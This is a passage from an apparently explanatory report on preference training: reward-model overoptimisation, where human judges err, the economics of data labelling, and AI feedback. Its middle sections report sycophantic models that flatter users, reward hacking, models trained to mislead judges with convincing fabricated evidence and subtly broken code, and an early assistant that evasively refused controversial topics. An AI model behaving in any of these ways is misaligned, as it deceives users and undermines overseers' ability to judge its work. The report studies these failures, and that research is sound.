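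Measuring the effect with people would take an enormous number of judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a model in their place. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised a policy against a small reward model and tracked what the gold model thought of the results. They tried both reinforcement learning and *best-of-n sampling*, in which the policy writes $n$ answers and the small reward model picks one. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

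$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

with different values of $a$ and $b$ for each method. Here $a$ governs the early improvement and $b$ the decline. To take invented numbers, if $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0.25, best-of-n sampling does best at $d = 2$, which corresponds to picking from about 150 answers. By $d = 4$, the whole gain has gone. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, then confirmed it with up to 60,000.

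Larger reward models and more comparisons both improved the gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance. The KL penalty made the policy stop earlier on the same curve, as halting the training would have done, but did not raise the curve. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

Random error in the reward model can explain only part of the pattern. Picking the highest-scoring answers favors those the model overrates by chance, so the true gain is smaller than it looks. Ordinary kinds of noise do not turn that gain into a loss, however. A fall in true quality requires a more serious problem, such as answers unlike any in the comparisons. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

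DPO has the same weakness, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, 2024) used DPO and two related methods to train models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, and had GPT-4 judge the summaries. As KL divergence increased, quality rose and then fell, and the formula for reinforcement learning fitted this pattern well. Under weak KL penalties, the models peaked after about a quarter of the data and then got worse, even though they had not yet seen any comparison twice.

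Both studies used models as judges, so neither captures the mistakes people make when judging. Lambert describes a 2022 experiment that did use human data, in which Bai and colleagues at Anthropic split a collection of human preferences in half and trained a reward model on each half. Reinforcement learning against one reward model at first raised the scores from both, but after about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that model no longer carried over to the other. This shows that the later gains weren't real improvements, but not that people would have noticed a decline.

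How hard a developer can safely push depends on how many comparisons they have. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a rule that the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence the developer allows. Allowing much more than $\log M$ brings no further benefit and risks over-optimisation. The researchers tested the dependence on $M$ with a 70-billion-parameter judge and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The square-root formula fitted closely, though a plain logarithm did nearly as well. On either formula, returns diminish steeply: multiplying the number of comparisons by 500, from one end of that range to the other, raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%. The experiment selected or reweighted existing answers and did not train a policy, so whether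 the rule holds for full reinforcement learning with human judges is still open.

The standard remedy is to keep collecting human comparisons of the current policy's answers, retraining the reward model each time before continuing. Under some simplifying assumptions, the formula of Gao and colleagues implies that splitting the same distance $d$ into $k$ rounds adds $b\,d\log k$ to the final score, so each extra round helps less than the one before. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports similar diminishing gains in later experiments with repeated rounds. A reward model becomes less reliable as the policy it trains moves away from the answers people judged, so it is hard to rely on comparisons collected only once.

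### Preference training in current models

Preference training was central to InstructGPT, but it is now one of several stages, and some developers leave it out. The practical guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes it as good at shaping a model's taste but poor at making its answers correct, and says developers often skip it for reasoning and agent work where a program can check the result. Developers of general-purpose assistants still tend to include it. According to Lambert, Tülu 3 was trained on about a million preference pairs after supervised fine-tuning and before a small amount of reinforcement learning with automatic checks. DeepSeek did most of R1's reinforcement learning on checkable problems, then added preference-based reward models in a final stage to improve the model for general use.

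Preference methods are more firmly established in image generation, where a picture's attractiveness can't be checked against a correct answer. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) examined ten technical reports published between April 2025 and April 2026 and found that the final training stage they described had converged on combining DPO with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm.

A preference stage does not require new human judgements. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open post-training recipe, took prompts from HH-RLHF, a public preference collection, but did not train on the choices recorded with them. An existing open reward model scored the answers instead, so human preferences could reach the new model only through that reward model's training data. It is unclear how common this is among the leading companies because, as Lambert notes, the balance of human and model-made preferences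 in their latest models is not public.

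## Where human judges go wrong

A reward model fitted to people's choices learns their mistakes along with their tastes. Human judges go wrong when they disagree with one another, prefer the worse answer, or cannot tell which answer is right. Hiring more judges averages out careless slips but does not correct a mistake that most of them make.

### When judges disagree

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers who judged its early assistant about 63% of the time. That is only 13 points above the 50% expected if both groups had chosen between answers at random. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another 73% of the time, and a second group, whom Ouyang and colleagues hired without a screening test, agreed 77% of the time.

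How often judges agree depends heavily on what they are comparing. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) had people compare summaries of Reddit posts, and agreement ranged from about 65% for the least proficient judges on the closest comparisons to about 85% for the best judges on the easiest ones. Using the majority choice of three judges raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Careless mistakes could explain these two figures almost entirely. If judges and researchers each picked the better summary 83% of the time and erred independently, the figures would be 72% and 78%.

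Slips explain much less of the disagreement over open-ended chat requests. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two collections in which several people had judged each pair of answers. The judges' preferences diverged on 39% of pairs in one collection and 24% in the other. The researchers read samples of the pairs that judges disagreed on, and more than three-quarters of the disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or an unclear request. For example, when asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one model wrote 356 words and another wrote 53, and neither length is a mistake. Errors in the answers played a part in only 14% of disagreements in one collection and 24% in the other.

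The Bradley-Terry formula cannot represent differences between people's preferences. Suppose 60% of people always prefer the short answer about necklaces and 40% always prefer the long one. The formula fits this with a reward gap of $\log(0.6/0.4)$, about 0.41, just as it would if every person chose the short answer 60% of the time. Reinforcement learning then magnifies the gap. If the reference policy gives each answer half the time and the KL penalty's $\beta$ is 0.1, the best policy gives the short answer 98% of the time, so the 40% who prefer the long answer almost never get it.

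Real reward models also give clearly different scores to answers that judges disagree about. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained one to score answers from 1 to 5. Its scores for two answers differed by an average of 1.57 points where the judges agreed, and still by 1.34 where some judges strongly preferred one answer and some strongly preferred the other.

Human feedback can do more harm when people's values differ. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Trained on their feedback, the chatbot mentions the grant less, which greatly harms the few who need it.

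The paper proves that a reward model fitted in the usual way ranks answers by their *Borda count*, a voting rule. If $p(a,b)$ is the share of judges who prefer answer $a$ to answer $b$, the Borda count of $a$ is its average over the set $A$ of all possible answers:

$$\text{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{b \in A} p(a,b)$$

This counts how many people prefer an answer, not how much they care. Suppose mentioning the grant lowers the benefit by 1 point for each of the 80% who are well off and raises it by 10 points for each of the other 20%. Users gain 1.2 points on average, but the answer that mentions the grant loses 80% of its comparisons, so the reward model ranks it lower. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose predicting a range of scores for each answer, which would at least show developers where people are likely to differ.

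*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that people asked to choose between two answers sometimes have no preference, or only a weak one that the wording of the task can shape. It also argues that developers have no good tools for telling these choices from ones that reflect firm preferences.

### Preferring agreement

Sycophancy is a harder problem, because judges may agree with one another and still reward the wrong thing. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it. They often backed down when a user answered a correct reply with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up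 to 27%.

To test whether human choices encourage this, the researchers took 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, the preference dataset used to train Anthropic's early assistant. GPT-4 labelled each pair of answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. A statistical model then predicted from these labels which answer the person had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, but the effect was modest. No single feature changed an answer's chances of being chosen by more than about 6%, and being more truthful also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

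Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model used to train Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. That comparison favored the persuasive answer, because the researchers had picked it from 4,096 attempts and the correction explained nothing. The reward model usually scored a correction that explained the error above the persuasive answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the persuasive answer higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers who compared the same kinds of answer mostly chose the correction with an explanation, though less often as the misconceptions got harder.

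Agreeing with a user is often right, and newer measurements try to account for that. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues used a model to grade more than 40,000 examples from three preference datasets on how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. In HH-RLHF, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare models, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset collected in five countries. Much of the gap came from cases where the user was right.

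These averages combine very different results. When users made mistaken moral claims, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23 points, while Community Alignment's judges leaned slightly against it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that part of this difference may arise because Chatbot Arena's voters are choosing an answer for themselves. Inspired by the researcher John Schulman, Lambert asks whether someone other than the person who wrote the prompt should judge the answers.

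People may have most trouble judging advice about their own lives. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 2,000 Reddit posts in which the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who talked to a sycophantic version became about 25% more convinced that they were right and about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers more highly and were more inclined to use it again, so training on their ratings would have rewarded the worse advice.

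### The GPT-4o update

An update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, had this fault. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to make impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Its later account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explained that the update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI believed these changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It added that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not report how much each change contributed, so the thumbs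 data are a likely but unproven cause.

The checks before release had relied partly on the same kind of judgement. A small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and sided with the users. It later said this was the wrong call and promised that such doubts could block a launch even when the metrics were good.

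Newer models are still sometimes sycophantic. Willison (2026) quotes an Anthropic study of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Targeted training can reduce sycophancy. After Anthropic added training data on guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic in conversations about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6.

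### When judges cannot tell

In 2022, Anthropic's crowdworkers had instructions to reward only answers that were both helpful and honest. They still often preferred answers with broken web links, an error that is easier to check than most because they only had to click.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured what happens when a model trains on the approval of people who miss errors. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model of the same size wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the program and write their own tests. The researchers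 knew the correct answers and compared the judges' verdicts on the models' work before and after reinforcement learning.

| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, with a reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, with a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
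| Programming, with a reward for passing two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' answers were barely more correct after training, but people approved of them more often. In the first reading experiment, the judges ended up doing worse than chance. The programming judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't putting in less effort.

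Training had made the models' mistakes harder to detect. On the reading task, they produced more convincing made-up evidence and supported one option throughout, whereas the original model might start by supporting one and finish by supporting the other. Their faulty programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the obvious errors that people look for first. Some passed every test the judges wrote but failed most of the full test set.

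The programming result is partly reward hacking, because the reward was an automatic stand-in for human judges. Wen and colleagues chose this stand-in after watching how people checked programs, and it matched the judges' verdicts almost as well as the judges matched one another. The time limit on the reading task was also severe, since the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take perhaps 15 minutes to read. But the people whose judgements were used to train the first reward model had no time limit, and training on those judgements still produced answers that misled others.

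Reinforcement learning produces this result without any intention to deceive. Wrong answers that judges catch score low and become rarer, while those they miss score as well as right ones. A model can gain approval by learning to do the task if it is within reach, but otherwise making more convincing mistakes may be easier. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models did improve at the tasks, and their remaining errors misled people far less often.

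Judging gets harder as models surpass their judges, because obvious mistakes disappear first and the rest take more expertise or time to find. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) notes that even trained annotators may not be experts in all the mathematics and programming they judge. Someone who cannot follow a proof can still notice whether it is fluent, confident and well laid out, and a model can learn to write proofs that way whether or not they are correct.

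### Helping the judge

One response, called *scalable oversight*, is to keep human judges and make their job easier. A critique model can point out possible errors in an answer, so that the person checks a specific complaint instead of searching for problems. In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers, and each gains by exposing the other's false evidence. Developers can also divide a long piece of work into parts small enough to check, or have a model write test cases for a program.

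All of these methods assume that people can recognise a flaw once someone points it out. This assumption may fail when the judge can understand neither the complaint nor the reply, or when the better debater is defending the wrong answer. Wen and colleagues note that most research on helping human judges had not tested its methods on subtle, misleading errors, though they credit Saunders and colleagues' 2022 study of critiques with doing so.

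They tried to detect misleading answers automatically but failed. They used a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. In earlier research, a probe had identified faulty programs from a model deliberately trained to write them, scoring 99.3% on a scale where guessing scores 50%. An improved version did little better than guessing on the models that had learned to mislead through ordinary reinforcement learning.

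Human judges can agree more often when they are asked simpler questions, such as rating one quality at a time. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers who gave one overall verdict on each pair of answers agreed 61.65% of the time. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, agreement rose to 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. Higher agreement doesn't mean the verdicts were more accurate, but separate verdicts also let developers decide how to trade helpfulness against safety.

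Another way to help judges is to give them a real choice. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in five countries about which answers they preferred to everyday requests. Their choices varied widely between religious and secular values, and between self-expression and security. The English answers of 21 leading models matched only 41% of these preferences. Judges usually compare answers sampled from such models, so many never see the one they would have chosen. On average, only 15% of sets of four sampled answers included one reflecting traditional values. Asking one model to write four answers representing diverse values raised this to 60%. Making the sampling more random or drawing answers from all 21 models did not reliably help.

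## Who does the work and what it costs

When judges can't tell a right answer from a wrong one, a developer can hire experts who can, which is one reason the workforce behind AI training has changed so much. Fifteen years ago, many of these workers earned pennies for labelling pictures. The workforce now includes lawyers, chemists and screenwriters, some of whom earn more than $100 an hour. Many of them now write the tests that a machine will use to mark a model's answers, instead of marking the answers one at a time themselves.

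### From labelling pictures to writing tests

*Feeding the machine*, a 2025 feature in The Verge, describes how the work changed with each new training technique. The large image collections of the early 2010s depended on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where thousands of people labelled photographs of cats and dogs. Developers of self-driving cars then needed people to draw boxes around stop signs and traffic cones, and Scale AI supplied them through a platform called Remotasks. After ChatGPT came out, chatbot developers wanted people to rate answers. As the answers improved, rating them took more knowledge. For example, only someone with medical training can reliably judge medical advice. Surge AI, Scale's main rival in this work, paid around $30 an hour.

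The latest change followed the success of reinforcement learning in maths and programming, where a program can check the result. No program can check whether a legal brief is good, so developers pay professionals to list what a good one contains. This list is called a *rubric*, and a model uses it to grade answers. OpenAI has published examples in a medical benchmark. One question is about an unresponsive neighbour, and an answer earns credit for advising the user to check for a pulse, find a defibrillator and perform CPR, and for meeting 16 other criteria.

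A single rubric can take ten hours or more to write. In ten hours, one of the contractors who helped Christiano and colleagues train simulated robots could have compared about 9,000 pairs of video clips. People in the industry told The Verge that a laboratory may order tens or hundreds of thousands of rubrics for one training run. At ten hours each and an assumed wage of $50 an hour, 100,000 rubrics would cost $50 million.

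Professionals also help build *RL environments*, simulated workplaces in which a model can practise. Barber and Denain questioned 18 people in the field for the research institute Epoch AI in early 2026. They give the example of a copy of Airbnb's website in which the model must find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a good copy of a complex product such as the workplace chat program Slack can cost around $300,000. Each task in an environment usually costs another $200 to $2,000. A laboratory that wants exclusive rights to the material pays four or five times as much.

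### One assignment from start to finish

Mercor, a San Francisco company founded in 2023, supplies people for all of this work. Josh Dzieza (2026) interviewed more than 30 data workers, many of them from Mercor, for a feature in The Verge and New York magazine. One, whom he calls Katya, had moved from journalism into content marketing and found that AI had automated much of that work.

One worker found Mercor through an advertisement for copywriting at $45 an hour or more. An AI interviewer named Melvin asked about her CV by webcam. A few weeks later, Mercor offered her a job on condition that she sign a contract, submit to a background check and install monitoring software. She joined a Slack channel where hundreds of people were already working.

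For each task, the workers made up a request that someone might put to a chatbot, wrote the ideal reply, and drew up a detailed checklist of what made it ideal. This took several hours, and other workers then reviewed the result. Each task supplied three of the five kinds of human input: a demonstration (the reply), goals and criteria (the request and checklist), and judgements (the reviews).

Katya enjoyed the work and thought the pay was very good. Managers never told her whose model she was training. Two days after she started, Mercor paused the project, and a few days after that a supervisor announced that it was over. She had been counting on the money to rent an apartment.

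Her next offer arrived at 6:30 on a Sunday evening, with an introductory call 45 minutes later. A third project was nearly the same as the first but paid $8 an hour less. She also had to find requests that the model could not yet handle, with no extra time to do it. Customers ask for these "stumpers" because reinforcement learning compares better and worse attempts, so a model learns nothing more from a task it always succeeds at.

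The stops and starts come partly from the way laboratories develop models. In a typical case that people in the industry described to Dzieza, a laboratory finds its model weak at chemistry and orders data from a vendor, which recruits chemists. Once they have produced a batch, work stops while the laboratory tests how the data affects the model. The laboratory may then ask for something slightly different that takes longer to make. The vendor has already quoted a price, so it cuts pay or presses people to work faster. Or the laboratory may decide it has enough chemistry data, and the chemists have no more work.

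### Pay, workers and revenue

In late 2025, Mercor was advertising contract work at $20 to $185 an hour, while Surge offered up to $1,000 an hour for the expertise of start-up chief executives and venture capitalists, according to Slashdot's summary of a Bloomberg report, *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*. Few people earn close to the top rate for long. Dzieza met a playwright making $10,000 a month and people who had gone months without work.

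Mercor told Fortune (2026) that it hired 30,000 contractors in 2025, 80% of them in the United States. Some worked ten hours a week and others 40 or more. By March 2026, it said around 30,000 people worked on its platform each week. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, its chief executive, Brendan Foody (2026), writes of more than five million experts in its network "getting paid to train frontier AI models". The company's accounts make it very unlikely that most of them earn much.

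Those accounts come from financial documents described in The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. Mercor had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products are built. Its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The half-year revenue was 70% higher than revenue for the whole of 2025, which implies about $360 million for that year. The Chinese technology site Zhidongxi (2026) summarizes the report but mistakes the 70% for year-on-year growth. Growth over the first half of 2025 must have been faster.

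Zhidongxi also reports that Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors. That comes to roughly $410 million in six months, or $2.3 million a day. Split among five million people, it would be about $80 each for the six months, while 30,000 people would each get a little over $500 a week, which is plausible for part-time professional work.

Surge is probably larger. It reportedly took in more than $1 billion in 2024, and *Edwin Chen's Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI* (Moreau, 2026) puts its 2025 revenue at $1.4 billion. Scale reportedly had revenue of $870 million in 2024 and expected $2 billion in 2025, but its figures also include software and government contracts. In June 2025, Meta bought 49% of Scale and hired its chief executive, and rival laboratories took their business elsewhere, though some later returned. *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs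 in Fresh Restructuring* (Faisal, December 2026) reported that Scale had laid off dozens of employees from the team that serves AI laboratories. Scale replied that it was still investing in that business.

There is no reliable total for what laboratories spend on this work. Investors and industry insiders gave The Verge a rough estimate of more than $10 billion for 2025, most of it spent by about five companies. Mercor, Surge and Scale together account for less than $4 billion of that, even if Scale met its forecast. Unless the estimate is too high, the rest would have to go to the many smaller vendors and the laboratories' own staff.

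### Working conditions

Mercor's monitoring software, Insightful, records what people do on their computers and times their work to the second. Mercor can deduct time that the program classes as unproductive, and anyone who stops typing for a few minutes gets a message to check whether they have been working. Dzieza spoke to a television writer who was so worried about missing his targets that he switched Insightful off while he read the instructions, and was not paid for that time.

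Vendors say they need the software to count hours accurately and to stop workers from using AI, which would defeat the purpose of paying for human expertise. But tight time targets can encourage workers to use AI. One retail specialist first had eight hours to devise each stumper, then five, then three and a half. She turned Insightful off, asked ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot for help, and had another chatbot make the result sound more human. Customers who pay for human data may therefore be getting some AI-written data.

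Pay can fall abruptly. In November 2025, Mercor ended a project for Meta on which about 5,000 people were labelling Instagram videos for $21 an hour. It then invited them to do the same job, under a new name, for $16, which was below the minimum wage in California and some other states. A supervisor wrote that Mercor would not actively recruit in those states, but that people already on the project could continue at the new rate.

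Secrecy weakens the workers' position further. Under their confidentiality agreements, they may describe their projects only in general terms and may not name the customer, even if they find out who it is, so they have trouble proving their experience to another employer. Conditions are similar at Surge, where workers may learn that they have lost their jobs only when they log in and find no tasks, which they call the "dash of death".

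Labelling harmful material can also cause psychological damage. In January 2023, TIME reported that workers in Kenya took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour to label descriptions of child sexual abuse, torture and suicide for a filter OpenAI was building. All four of the workers TIME interviewed said the job had scarred them mentally. Their employer, Sama, said it offered sessions with licensed therapists. Better-paid work can also involve explicit material that workers did not expect. According to a lawsuit filed in December 2025, one man accepted a Mercor project without knowing what it involved, then had to choose between recording sexually explicit scripts and risking removal from the platform.

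That suit is one of three class actions that workers brought against Mercor in the six months before Dzieza's article. In all three, the workers argue that Mercor controls them so closely that it should treat them as employees. Employees, unlike contractors, may be entitled to overtime, breaks and unemployment benefits. Surge and Scale have faced similar suits, and Scale was settling. Mercor's spokesperson, Heidi Hagberg, told Dzieza that project work can pause or end at any time as clients' needs change, and that many complaints came from people who had expected something like a full-time job.

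### What the spending shows about removing people

Laboratories are paying more for human input each year, which suggests that it isn't already vanishing from AI training, but spending is a loose measure of how much people contribute. Part of the growth at Scale's competitors came from customers who left Scale, and a budget that once paid for raters at $30 an hour buys fewer hours from specialists at $150 an hour. Barber and Denain report that laboratories are doing more of this work in-house, so a fall in vendors' revenue wouldn't necessarily mean that people were contributing less.

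How these costs compare with computing costs depends on which computing is counted. The computer scientist Daniel Kang estimates in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* that good human data for post-training costs more than the marginal computing, which is the extra computing needed to train a model. Barber and Denain instead compare spending on environments with a company's whole research computing budget. OpenAI was expected to spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026, about twice the 2025 figure. Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over a year.

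The kind of work laboratories buy is a better guide to people's role in training than the amount they spend. As people write rubrics and build environments, their work is shifting from making judgements towards setting goals and criteria, and an hour of this work can support far more training. The start-up Mechanize estimates that a laboratory spends about $2,400 on computing for each reinforcement learning task, more than most tasks cost to make.

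Tasks also become less useful as models improve. One researcher told Barber and Denain that a laboratory might drop a task once the model succeeds about 70% of the time. Work in a whole field can end for the same reason. Dzieza interviewed a linguist who had been writing three or four rubrics a week, until the model became so good at finding the right papers that he struggled to complete one. The project ended, and by the time of the interview he had been out of work for five months. The advertisements he was seeing by then were for doctors, human-resources managers and teachers.

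Demand for people can keep growing in this way only while there are new fields to move into or harder problems to set in the old ones. Kang points out that if laboratories are right about where AI is heading, better models should need less human data. For example, a model that had learned maths and accounting could complete a tax return without new examples on tax law. But in late 2025 he saw laboratories buying ever more specialised data.

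Data vendors benefit from the view that people will remain necessary. In a post announcing that investors had valued Mercor at $20 billion, Foody writes that demand for specialised knowledge "compounds" as models improve. Scale sells tests that show developers where their models are weak, and hopes they will then buy its data to fix those weaknesses. Laboratories have the opposite incentive, because they justify their heavy spending partly by promising systems that can do most human work.

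Mercor also expects foundation-model companies to provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030, as it sells more to other businesses, according to Zhidongxi. In July 2026 it announced the purchase of Deeptune, a start-up that builds copies of office software for AI agents to practise in. Foody had already backed Deeptune, according to *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026). Some researchers think such environments could replace human feedback for certain tasks, but Mercor maintains that human experts will remain irreplaceable in complex, high-stakes fields such as law.

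## AI feedback in place of human labels

Developers now use language models for much of the judging that people used to do. For a cent or two, a model can compare two answers as a human contractor would, by reading both, following some instructions and picking one. According to Lambert, this *AI feedback* began as a substitute for human comparisons. Developers later used the same kind of model judge to evaluate finished models and to grade answers against rubrics.

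### Constitutional AI

Anthropic trained an early assistant on human judgements of harm. Crowdworkers rewarded it for dodging harmful requests, so it became evasive and often refused to discuss controversial subjects at all. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) replaced those judgements with 16 written principles, which they called a constitution. They started with a model trained on human feedback only to be helpful, so it would also help with harmful requests.

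In the first stage of training, this model rewrote its own answers:

1. The model receives a prompt meant to provoke a bad answer, such as a request for help with hacking into a neighbour's wifi. It recommends an app.
2. A program picks a principle at random and instructs the model to identify what is harmful in its answer. The model replies that hacking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal.
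3. The program then instructs the model to remove the harmful content. The revised answer advises against hacking and warns of legal trouble.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, with a new principle each time, until there are four revisions.
5. The researchers fine-tune a pretrained model on the revisions, mixed with ordinary helpful answers.

The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were generally less harmful than the original answers. Skipping the critique made little difference for large models, though Bai and colleagues kept it because it might show the model's reasoning.

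The second stage replaced the people who compare answers. The fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt. Another model received the conversation, both answers and a principle for choosing between them, such as picking what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The probabilities it gave answers A and B became the label for training the reward model. If it gave A a probability of 0.8, the reward model learned that A was probably rather than certainly better. The rest of the process was ordinary RLHF.

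AI feedback replaced human labels only for judging harm. The reward model learned from 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. People also wrote 42,496 of the harmful prompts, all the principles, and worked examples of critiques, revisions and comparisons for the models to follow.

Crowdworkers found the new assistant less harmful than one trained on human judgements of harm, and it was almost never evasive. But the test favoured the new assistant, because these crowdworkers were told to prefer a thoughtful refusal to an evasive one, while the people who supplied the older human data were not. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from better instructions, which human labellers could also have followed.

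Too much training made the assistant harsh towards users who sent harmful prompts, or led it to reassure them that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". Rewriting some of the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help. With human labels, a similar change could have required collecting new comparisons.

### AI labels against human labels

Constitutional AI changed too many things at once to show whether AI labels were as good as human ones. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023), a Google paper on reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), compared the two directly. It used the same prompts and answers for both methods, with labels from either people or PaLM 2, then Google's main language model.

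In 71% of comparisons, people preferred summaries from the model trained on AI labels to those from a model that had only been fine-tuned. The figure for the model trained on human labels was 73%. For helpful conversation, the figures were 63% with AI labels and 64% with human labels. When people compared the two methods directly, they had no clear preference. On harmful prompts, they rated 88% of answers harmless after AI feedback and 76% after human feedback. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels.

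In one experiment, the judge and the model being trained started as copies of the same model. The judge rated answers from 1 to 10, and reinforcement learning then trained the other copy on those ratings. People preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's 66% of the time. A model can therefore improve by learning from its own judgements, at least on tasks where judging an answer is easier than producing one.

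None of these tasks required professional knowledge. Lee and colleagues still recommended trained human experts as the gold standard for high-stakes fields such as medicine and law.

### What a fixed budget buys

The main advantage of AI feedback is its low price, which a comparison of equal numbers of labels leaves out. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) instead compared human and synthetic data at the same budget. They trained three base models, Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, to answer questions helpfully and to summarise Reddit posts. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred answers, then trained it with DPO on the preference pairs.

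For the synthetic data, an 8-billion-parameter model wrote both sides of each conversation and two possible final answers. A 32-billion-parameter model then voted 32 times on which answer was better, with their order shuffled. Models therefore replaced the human users as well as the human judges. Each pair cost 1.02 cents for helpfulness and 1.94 cents for summaries, and nearly all of that was for the voting.

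The human data came from existing collections, which Banerjee and colleagues priced at $1.30 per pair. They based this estimate on an Anthropic project that had paid crowdworkers at least $60,000. At these prices, $400 buys about 128 times as many synthetic helpfulness pairs as human ones:

| Budget | Human pairs | Synthetic pairs, helpfulness | Synthetic pairs, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | 9,800 | 5,200 |
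| $400 | 307 | 39,200 | 20,600 |
| $1,000 | 769 | 98,000 | 51,500 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | not tested | not tested |

Synthetic data matched or beat human data at every budget where the researchers tried both. Most of its benefit came from the first few hundred dollars of spending, and then results levelled off or got worse. Olmo's win rate on helpfulness, measured against a set of reference answers, fell from 87.6% to 79.4% when the budget reached $1,000.

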